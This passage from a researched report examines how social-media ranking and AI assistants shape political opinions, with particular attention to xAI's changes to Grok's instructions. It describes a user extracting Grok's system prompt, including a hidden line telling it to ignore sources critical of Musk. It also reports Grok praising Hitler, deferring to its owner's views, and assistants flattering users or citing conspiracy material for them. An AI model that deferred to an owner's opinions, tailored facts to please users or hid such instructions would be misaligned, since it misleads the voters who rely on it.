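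Guess and colleagues had cautioned in the original paper that their results might have differed if they had compared the usual algorithm with another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge this caveat but consider it insufficient, because the usual algorithm was itself changing.

Their objection is fair, and it seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding about attitudes less, because the emergency measures widened the difference in untrustworthy content between the two feeds, and people's attitudes still did not diverge. However, the experiment can't show how Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have affected people in those weeks, since hardly anyone was using it.

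Another limitation is that the experiments used a chronological feed as the comparison, which is only one alternative. It showed users more untrustworthy content but less abuse, so the effects may have partly cancelled out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked posts on X with a browser extension and showed that more targeted changes to a feed can affect how people feel about their political opponents (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*).

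### Switching the algorithm on at X

The Meta experiments all took something away from people who had been using the company's algorithms, often for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when people start using a ranking algorithm. They didn't need X's cooperation, because users could choose between a "For you" tab, which the algorithm ranks, and a "Following" tab, which at the time showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order.

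The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In a first survey in July 2023, 76% said they were using the algorithmic feed, X's default. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and promised them $2.50 if they stayed on it for about seven weeks and answered a second survey. Of the 4,965 people who answered the second survey, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

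This let the researchers run two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, some switched the algorithm on and the rest left it off. Of the 3,759 who had started on the algorithmic feed, some switched it off and the rest left it on.

The table gives the average effect of each switch in standard deviations. For the political attitudes in the first four rows, a positive number means a conservative shift.

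| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| All policy and news questions combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Seeing the investigations of Trump as unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |

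Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on engagement and on all four measures of political attitudes, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. About 25% of the people who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky.

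The combined index has a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so the true effect might be a third of the headline figure or nearly double it. The group whose algorithm was switched off was three times as large as the group whose algorithm was switched on, so a small sample does not explain why switching it off had no detectable effect. The researchers would almost certainly have seen a shift of 0.12 SD back towards liberal positions.

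Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the liberal shares were 33% and 32%. The biggest political difference was in who was posting. News organisations supplied 26.7% of the chronological feed but only 11.3% of the algorithmic one, and political activists made up some of the difference.

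### Why switching it off might change nothing

The researchers' explanation is that people follow accounts the algorithm shows them and keep following them afterwards. Suppose the resident who wanted to know about the train strike sees an activist's post blaming the union, finds it persuasive and follows the activist. If the resident later switches to the chronological feed, the activist's posts will still appear, because that feed shows posts from everyone the resident follows.

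The researchers had lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, and no more likely to follow liberal ones. Those who had switched it off followed much the same accounts as those who hadn't. The chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched it on.

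A chronological feed therefore still reflects the algorithm's influence if its user chose which accounts to follow while using the algorithm. This could also explain Meta's results. By 2020, its algorithms had been suggesting posts, pages and groups for years, and three months of chronological order left in place the pages people already followed and the groups they had joined. This explanation would also fit an earlier trial in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised, since they lost the accounts they followed as well as the ranking.

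The experiment shows that the algorithm changed whom people followed, but it does not show the second half of this explanation, that those accounts changed people's opinions, because the same people also saw the algorithm's other choices every day. The researchers also did not switch anyone's algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again, which would have been the most direct way to test whether the new opinions last.

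### Other explanations for the difference between X and Facebook

Three differences between the experiments might explain why the algorithm mattered on X and not on Facebook. About half the posts in the X participants' feeds were political, compared with about 7% for the median Facebook user. The Facebook experiment ran during a presidential campaign, when people may be harder to influence than in the quiet summer of the X experiment. And X's owner, Elon Musk, may want a different feed from the one Meta wants. But these differences can't explain why switching the algorithm on mattered at X and switching it off did not, because both halves of the X experiment took place on the same platform in the same weeks.

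Musk's ownership may still have affected which way opinions moved. The experiment took place after he bought the company and about a year before he endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues mention earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before the purchase. An algorithm that promotes posts with many likes and replies could produce such a slant without any instruction from the owner. The experiment can't distinguish between these causes.

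Neither project found a change in affective polarisation, whether from a chronological feed or from X's algorithm. The effects the X team found were on opinions about current events. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, the University of St.Gallen's summary of the research, suggests that such opinions may shift within weeks while party loyalties take much longer. This makes the two projects' results look less contradictory, but Meta's researchers also asked about issues, and the X team found no effect on opinions about current events when people switched the algorithm off.

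The asymmetry in the X experiment may have arisen because its two halves involved different kinds of people, and this alternative explanation is the hardest to rule out. Everyone on the chronological feed in July 2023 had chosen it. These users were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X to follow serious news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the results to make the groups comparable on such traits. But, as the researchers accept, people who go out of their way to avoid an algorithm may differ in ways a survey doesn't measure. They may have seen less of this kind of content before and had more room to change, or they may pay closer attention to what they read.

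The explanation based on followed accounts is plausible for Meta's null results. Repeating the X experiment with new Facebook users could make it much stronger, though the effect might still be small because Facebook users see so little politics.

### Comparing these results with an assistant

The 0.12 SD effect at X is a useful but demanding benchmark for assistants. It comes from an unusually political platform and appears to be concentrated among Republicans and independents. The experiment changed how X selected and ordered posts for people who kept using it, so a comparable experiment with an assistant would change how it selects news for people who keep using it. Comparing people who have an assistant with people who don't would instead measure the effect of having one.

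The asymmetry also affects how researchers should test assistants. An assistant has no list of followed accounts, but it may have two years of memories about what its user likes to read, and the user may have stopped visiting other sources in that time. An experiment that switched off personalisation for a month could find no effect because the user's opinions and habits had already changed. Researchers would learn more by studying people who are just starting to use an assistant, and products as new as Muse and Dots still have many such users.

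Any effect of an assistant could easily be in a different direction. X's algorithm replaced news organisations with activists and entertainers, whereas an assistant that searches for an answer will often use news organisations as sources. Someone who switched from X to an assistant might therefore see more conventional reporting. But participants in the X experiment could see who had written each post and decide how far to trust that person. None of these experiments measured how readily people accept the same information when an assistant has rewritten it.

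## What assistants select when people ask about elections and news

X's algorithm showed people fewer posts from news organisations and more from activists. Several research teams have since recorded what assistants show people, mostly by asking the assistants about the American midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), cites estimates that between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on the survey's wording.

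### One question about 35 Senate races

Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five leading models the same simple, open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days before the election. A model could answer with voting procedures, the candidates' positions or the latest polls. They collected more than 15,750 answers, about five per model for each race and day, and recorded what the models searched for, found and cited.

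The models searched for different things when asked about elections. Claude looked for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. Gemini and GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, hardly ever looked for polls and concentrated on positions. Grok searched for nearly everything, including how to vote.

The models also cited different kinds of sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were candidates' campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either. More than half of its citations were news, and it also relied on Wikipedia and polls. So the Ohio voter would probably learn how to cast a ballot and what the candidates promise from GPT, and who is ahead and what journalists have been writing from Claude.

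The models also differed in the news source they cited most: AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok, even though Grok's owner had changed its instructions in 2025 to make it trust the media less. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. This counts against the prediction that assistants will give the whole country one account, as the three television networks did. But different sources can carry the same story. Yahoo republishes other outlets' articles, and two models could cite different pages about one poll. Some of the difference may also be chance, because a model that answers a question twice won't necessarily cite the same pages both times. To find out whether voters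 got different accounts of the race, researchers would have to compare the answers themselves.

### What assistants read when newspapers block them

Candidates' websites are a reasonable place to look up their promises, but an assistant that relies on them depends on material written to persuade. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* describes how, during Japan's snap election in early 2026, Miyazaki and a co-author asked four models for voting advice on behalf of 36,300 invented voters who differed in gender, region and political views.

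The models' recommendations depended mostly on policy. Changing a voter's position on a single issue moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing gender or region moved them by 0.5 to 7. But the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, which held about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house, to voters with left-leaning views. Three other parties took broadly similar positions on the tested issues, so a model that matched voters to parties by policy alone should have spread its recommendations among them. Newer models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed the same pattern when the researchers repeated the basic experiment.

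The researchers' explanation starts with the party's newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, which covers parliament, defence and the cost of living every day and is free to read online, while Japan's major national newspapers block AI companies' software. The party's website was among the sources the models cited most. When asked to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations, the models recognised every major newspaper and broadcaster but often labelled the party's site as independent journalism.

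If this explanation is right, nobody intended the result. The newspapers were protecting their income, and the party was publishing a newspaper, as it had done for decades. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. A stronger test would be to remove the party's website from the search results and check whether the recommendations spread out among the parties. The study also can't show any effect on votes, because its voters were not real people.

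American audits found that chatbots also cite partisan and state-controlled sites. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, examined 168 election answers from seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one site that looks like a local newspaper but has ties to a political network, and only one answer mentioned that a site was partisan. NewsGuard sells labels that would address this problem, and the percentage surely depends on which races its staff asked about. Still, a voter who sees an unfamiliar local paper among the links has little reason to suspect that it is partisan. The newsletter Anchor Change reports another audit, by Forum AI, in which about 15% of chatbot responses cited a foreign outlet under state control. The newsletter also points out that every news site that blocks AI companies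 leaves more room for those that don't.

### Whether the answer depends on who is asking

Miyazaki and Thompson did not vary who was asking, but an earlier study had. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) wrote 573 questions and 22 variations of each, some of which added a phrase such as "I am a Democrat". They put the resulting 12,000 or so queries to 12 models almost daily from July to November. All the models changed their answers to some extent when the user mentioned a personal trait, Gemini most and GPT least.

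Cen and colleagues acknowledge that few people introduce themselves to a chatbot in this way, but a chatbot can now get the same kind of information from its memory of earlier conversations. Sarah Cen suggested to Fortune (2025) that developers have chatbots start with a fairly generic answer to a political question and adapt it as the conversation continues.

The project's successor is the LLM Election Observatory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its researchers ask popular chatbots a fixed set of questions every few days, varying the user's location, party and identity to see what changes (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). Chara Podimata, who worked on both projects, says that "we know relatively little" about how political information from AI differs between groups of users (MIT News, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections*).

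In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) used five of the Observatory's questions in an experiment on memory. For each question, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic received the same ten articles: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one that contained a false claim or a conspiracy theory. In most of the 3,000 trials, the model also received a memory of one or two sentences about the user. Since the question and the articles stayed the same, any systematic difference from the trials without a memory came from those sentences.

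When a model had a memory that the user liked to read a certain publisher, it cited that publisher among its first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers out of every 100. A memory that the user was a Republican moved the first three citations to the right, by the equivalent of swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. The shift for a Democrat was smaller and not statistically significant, perhaps because all six models already leaned left without any memory. A control memory that the user kept a houseplant made no detectable difference. Hagar also tested whether the models would infer a user's politics from a job as a professor, one of the most Democratic occupations in the country, or an estate agent, one of the most Republican, and found no significant effect.

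One memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. This memory raised citations of the false or conspiratorial articles by 6.3 percentage points on average. Most of the increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited them in 24% of answers without the memory and 54% with it. OpenAI's three models never cited them. A model may cite an article to rebut it, but a user who already distrusts the media might follow the link anyway.

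The Princeton researchers tested ChatGPT in people's own accounts, with ChatGPT's real memories of them, whereas Hagar ran the models in purpose-built software. In the last four days before the election, 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent political questions to ChatGPT and recorded the replies. It sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), with no information about which answers had used memory.

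ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting is the same, so the researchers first measured how far apart two such answers were. Answers with different settings were 0.12 standard deviations further apart, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The researchers call these results preliminary.

Such averages can hide a few large changes. When a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote, ChatGPT gave a neutral answer with memory off but recommended the Democratic candidate with memory on. The AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on.

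The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. According to Tameez's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Nieman Lab, 2026), answers were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often with memory on, but the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. Hagar's models, by contrast, clearly changed their sources, probably because they had one memory, on a relevant subject, while a real account may contain two years of recipes and work emails and nothing about politics.

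An older experiment suggests that this can be haphazard. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tried to give new ChatGPT accounts a political history, but ChatGPT saved nothing to memory after eleven messages in favour of gun rights. Once they got it to store some views, its answers included more about the economy and local matters for the account with conservative memories, and more about democracy and global matters for the one with liberal memories.

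The Princeton result of 0.12 SD is a change in the text of an answer, whereas the effect of X's algorithm, also 0.12 SD, was a change in people's opinions over seven weeks. The Princeton result may understate personalisation somewhat, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

### Accuracy and tone in news summaries

Assistants' answers about the news can have problems other than slant. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% contained major inaccuracies, such as invented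 details or outdated facts.

Election audits a year later still found mistakes. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 6% of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate and another 6% were out of date. A further 16% were incomplete or unclear, and some of these left out a deadline or how voters could prove their identity. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong election date. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a much larger audit, of 151,872 answers from seven AI products. Accuracy varied substantially by product and by whether the question was in English or Spanish.

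The assistants were not responsible for every fault. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that some links chatbots gave were broken. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that many of the broken links led to government sources, and that the Trump administration had removed various publications on election security.

Summarising a given article is easier than answering a question about the news, because the assistant doesn't have to find anything. Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's browser Comet can each summarise the page a user has open. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected each browser's summaries of the same 13,777 articles, 41,331 summaries in all. The articles came from five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning American outlets.

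To measure accuracy, the researchers had an AI model break each summary into sentences and check every sentence against the article. The article supported 82.8% of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article didn't confirm, often background information the assistant had added. A typical summary had about ten sentences, so roughly one summary in four would contain a sentence that contradicted the article. Edge did best, with 88.3% of sentences supported, and Chrome worst, with 76.6%. The outlet's political leaning made no significant difference.

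The summaries were also blander than the articles. On average, 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones got a more neutral summary, while 95% of neutral articles got a neutral one. The browsers toned down about 1,650 slanted articles for every 440 neutral ones they gave a slant. Anger fell most. The browsers reduced it in 56% of the articles that expressed it and added it to only 2% of those that didn't. They reduced fear less often, in 21% of fearful articles, and increased it in 12% of calm ones.

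The summaries toned down articles unevenly, softening 41% of those favourable to Republicans but only 23% of those hostile to them. Edge was the extreme case, softening 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. Xia and colleagues think this may be because the articles expressed their sympathies differently, since open praise is easier to delete than criticism built into the choice of facts. That is plausible, but a conservative whose browser consistently softens favourable coverage of Republicans still has some grounds for complaint.

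None of these percentages measures what the summaries left out. Every sentence in a summary of the train strike could be supported by the article, even if the summary omitted the paragraph on the company's profits. To detect that, an auditor would have to list the article's important points and then count how many appear in the summary. Omissions matter particularly because people use summaries to avoid reading the article.

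### Evidence for a pull towards the centre

Xia and colleagues' results fit Burn-Murdoch's prediction, made in the Financial Times in March 2026, that assistants will moderate people's politics. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* reports that he drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters, and found that the major chatbots' answers clustered around mainstream positions while social media amplified fringe ones. His analysis mostly measured the chatbots' answers rather than their effect on users' beliefs.

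Whether a model's answers lean left or right depends on where one puts the centre. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution collected 180,126 judgements in which people compared models' answers to thirty political prompts. People, including Democrats, saw nearly all the leading models as left-leaning. A small change to the instructions reduced the lean, so developers could probably reduce it too. In Japan, the models directed left-leaning voters to the Communist Party when more moderate parties would have suited them about as well.

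Two of the studies MediaCat mentions concern beliefs. In one, from 2024, conversations with an AI model made people less confident in conspiracy theories. The other suggested that chatbots could reduce scepticism about climate change. The conspiracy study is impressive, but the researchers had told the model to argue against whichever theory the participant believed. It shows what an assistant can do when instructed to change someone's mind, which is a different task from summarising the news.

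The same reservation applies to the experiment in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025). The 1,265 participants rated how far they believed a political statement on a five-point scale, saw three responses to it and then rated it again. In the control group all three came from other participants, while in the treatment group one came from a bot that had the correct answer and tailored its message to the reader. People moved 0.35 points towards the truth with the bot and 0.10 without it. They also chose to follow other participants whose beliefs were more accurate. So personalised messages don't have to flatter people, but the researchers warn that a bot built to mislead could use the same methods.

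Experiments that test how calmer wording affects readers more closely match what browsers do. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) showed Republicans opinion headlines from the liberal broadcaster MSNBC. In the first experiment, an AI model replaced emotive words in some of the headlines with milder ones, but this did not affect how much readers trusted them. In the second, the model also changed how the headlines framed the issue. Conservatives then found the headlines more trustworthy and were more willing to engage with them, and liberals did not react against the change.

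Feroz and Kunst also asked six AI models to play conservative readers, and all six wrongly predicted that milder words would work. This is a reason for caution about Xia and colleagues' findings, because their study also relied on an AI model for most of its ratings of slant and anger. Xia and colleagues validated those ratings, but readers may still barely notice a difference that an AI model can detect reliably.

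Older evidence suggests that selection alone can influence voters. *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015), by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, describes experiments in which undecided voters looked up candidates on a mock search engine. Rankings that favoured one candidate could shift voting preferences by 20% or more, and many participants didn't notice the bias. However, many were Americans choosing between Australian politicians they knew little about, and participants had no other source during the experiment. Cen and colleagues note that some later research found the worries about search engines overstated.

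Users also select some of the information themselves. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu cite a 2024 study in which searching by conversation led people to seek out more information that matched their existing beliefs, even when the model was neutral. A two-keyword web search reveals little about a person's views, but someone who asks an assistant why the union is being so unreasonable has already taken a side. Moderate answers would have to overcome this tendency, and none of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary use to see whether they do.

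### A mathematical model of advice that aims to please

In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, the economists Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an assistant that aims both to give accurate advice and to make the user feel well off. In their model, the assistant knows more than the user about some fact that matters to both, and the second aim leads it to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to be true.

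A much simpler calculation than theirs, with invented numbers, illustrates the idea. Two passengers ask how much the drivers' pay claim would add to train fares, and the true answer is 8%. One supports the drivers and hopes for 0%. The other wants the claim to look extravagant and hopes for 12%. If the assistant gives accuracy three-quarters of the weight and the user's hopes one quarter, it tells the first passenger 6% and the second 9%. Passengers who believe these answers will disagree about a fact even though they used the same assistant. In the words of the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they "mistake political accommodation for information".

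A passenger who knows about the tilt can correct for it but still loses some information. If the truth were 4% instead of 8%, the first passenger would hear 3% instead of 6%, so a real difference of four points shrinks to three in the answers. If answers also vary a little at random, the smaller difference makes the two cases harder to tell apart. Egorov and Sonin find that users who know about the tilt learn less than they would from an honest assistant, and that their awareness can even make the assistant's messages less informative. People who are already better informed get more informative advice with less political tilt.

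The distortion is mild when people already believe what they would like to be true and does most damage when their hopes and beliefs conflict. This result goes against the usual idea of an echo chamber. It may be because a supporter of the drivers who is sure that fares won't rise needs no reassurance, while the assistant can most easily use a misleading answer to cheer up a supporter who fears that they will.

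All of this follows from the assumption that the assistant tailors its advice to please the user, and the mathematics can't show whether real assistants do. Egorov and Sonin suggest checking this by varying a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately and seeing how the advice changes. The audits so far have mostly varied the user's party, which changes both at once, since Republicans and Democrats differ in what they hope for and what they expect. Hagar's software could separate the two by giving a model two sentences as memories about the user, one about the result the user wants and one about the result the user expects.

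## Grok in 2025: a company changes what its assistant says and reads

Most of the slants researchers found in election answers seem to be unintended effects of training, search and blocked newspapers. Grok is different because its developer, xAI, repeatedly changed its instructions on political subjects during 2025 and acknowledged several of the changes.

Outsiders could follow much of this because Grok works partly in public. People on X can tag @grok under a post to ask whether it is true, and the reply, often shorter than 450 characters, appears publicly in the thread.

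An operator can change such replies quickly and at very little cost by editing the system prompt. Retraining the model is slower and more expensive, but it leaves no instruction in the prompt that a user could find and post online.

### February: an instruction to ignore critical sources

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and Musk called it "maximally truth-seeking". Within days it was telling some users that Musk spread more misinformation than anyone else, and that he and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. xAI dealt with the second problem by adding a line to the prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on death penalty cases.

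On February 23, users discovered that Grok's instructions included the line "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." According to eWeek, the line appeared after a user asked Grok who the biggest spreader of disinformation on X was and told it to "print out all instructions" it followed in answering. The Swedish site etn.se reproduced a transcript from that morning in which Grok's draft reply named Musk despite the instruction.

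Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed that the instruction was real. He blamed a former OpenAI employee, who he said had added it without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that Musk played no part, that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, and that this was the benefit of leaving prompts open to inspection. The instruction probably lasted a few days at most, since Grok 3 was only about a week old.

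The cause of a similar change that spring is less certain. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported that by April 13, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest source of misinformation and instead answered that the source was difficult to identify. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both did this, even when the reporter rephrased the question. The Decoder took this consistency as a sign that the change was deliberate. That is plausible, but this time there was no leaked instruction, and the only evidence was Grok's answers.

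### May: "white genocide" in answers about baseball

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the bot that replies on X. For several hours afterwards, Grok answered questions on all sorts of subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. One user who asked about a baseball pitcher's pay got a paragraph about attacks on white farmers that didn't mention baseball. Czopek (2025) notes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that there is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organised killings of white farmers, but Musk, who comes from the country, has often promoted claims similar to Grok's.

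Anyone could see that these replies were wrong, even without knowing about the prompt. They stopped within hours, and many were deleted. xAI took more than a day to respond. In a statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, it blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, against company policy. xAI did not say who had made the change.

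The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### July: new instructions about the media, and praise for Hitler

In June 2025, after Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, Musk said the answer was "parroting legacy media" and that he would fix the problem. He also asked people on X for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

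Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added two lines to the prompt, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Reporters could read the change this time because xAI had published it. In an earlier version, xAI had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authorities or media, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

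On July 8, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks, recommended Adolf Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the bot that evening. Three days later the company apologised and published an explanation, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI said an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally restored old instructions, which were live for 16 hours.

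xAI's engineers removed instructions and tested the results to identify the lines they thought responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others were instructions to "keep it engaging" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so Grok wrote hateful replies in hateful threads.

If xAI's account is right, nobody told Grok to praise Hitler, and the posts came partly from an instruction to be engaging. Press reports had linked the posts to the line about politically incorrect claims, but xAI did not include that line among the instructions it blamed. Most feeds are also designed to be engaging.

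xAI removed the old instructions and published a new prompt. Musk seems to have concluded that prompts were not enough. On July 12, in a post quoted by Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok this way, but "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He said the next foundation model would be much better.

### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinion

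xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, in the middle of all this. Users soon noticed that it sometimes checked what Musk thought before giving an opinion. The software developer Simon Willison paid for a subscription to see for himself, as he describes in *Grok* (2025). He asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. The summary of its reasoning that Grok displays to users showed a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, followed by the answer "Israel".

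Willison got Grok to print its system prompt and its search instructions, and neither mentioned Musk. His best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so treated Musk's opinions as a guide to its own. Grok responded differently when he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support. It ignored the one-word limit and compared both sides' arguments at length. In tests published by SpaceDaily, the news agency AFP found that Grok consulted Musk's posts on some questions but not on most.

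On July 15, xAI largely confirmed Willison's guess. Grok had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said in order to align with the company. xAI added a line telling it to rely on "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The behavior lasted about six days in public. It came from what the model had learned about its owner, and a company that wanted such a result could have produced it without a written instruction.

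### What published prompts leave out

Publishing prompts was an improvement, and it is how outsiders learned of the July 4 change. But in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that one of the lines xAI blamed for the Hitler posts was missing from the history of its published prompts. xAI was copying the prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended automating this.

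You also can't detect changes inside a model by reading its prompt. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude in which it had amplified the internal features that represent the Golden Gate Bridge. If someone asked how to spend $10, this version suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll, though nothing in a prompt had caused it to do so. Anthropic announced the experiment and meant the effect to be obvious.

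People discovered the Grok incidents because the replies were public and often absurd, and because Grok would print its instructions and show its searches. An assistant that left one paragraph out of a private summary of the train strike would provide none of these clues. We also know only about the changes that people caught, so we can't infer much from how briefly they lasted about how long a subtler one would last.

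### How far Grok's answers moved

To measure the effect of xAI's system prompts, The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under prompts that xAI had used at different times. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say without neutral statistics under the May 16 prompt, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Under the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

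By July 11, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData, 2025). The Times also tested a version sold to businesses, which lacked these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that most of the slant at the time came from the prompt. It also suggests that a prompt gives a company only imprecise control over an assistant's politics, since xAI presumably did not want a third of the answers to move left.

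A later comparison shows why average scores can be misleading. The political scientist Joan Timoneda tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July with the same scripted conversations (*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, 2026). In each, an invented user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked about abortion, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran fifty conversations for each identity with each version of Grok. An AI model scored the replies from 0 (most opposed to abortion) to 10 (most in favour of legal access).

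Grok 3 refused most of the time, but when it answered, it agreed with whoever was asking. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative users. Grok 4.3 no longer agreed with liberals. Its answers to strongly liberal users averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often they had pressed, while its answers to strongly conservative users averaged 0.83. If refusals count as a neutral 5, however, the overall averages are 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, and an auditor could easily dismiss the difference.

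Timoneda cautions that the data can't show whether xAI intended the change. Grok 3 is no longer available to test, so the comparison depended on earlier conversations that Timoneda had saved.

Evidence from ballots supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. In November 2025 the conservative site PJ Media (2025), citing a few screenshots, complained that Grok was recommending Democrats to people who showed it sample ballots. A year later, researchers required AI models to name a single candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% (Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026)). OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

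xAI has also started to produce reference material that assistants can read. Its encyclopedia, Grokipedia, opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles written by its language model. Early studies found its articles framed further to the right than Wikipedia's, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026), and AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026. Its framing may therefore reach people who have never used Grok.

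### xAI's defence

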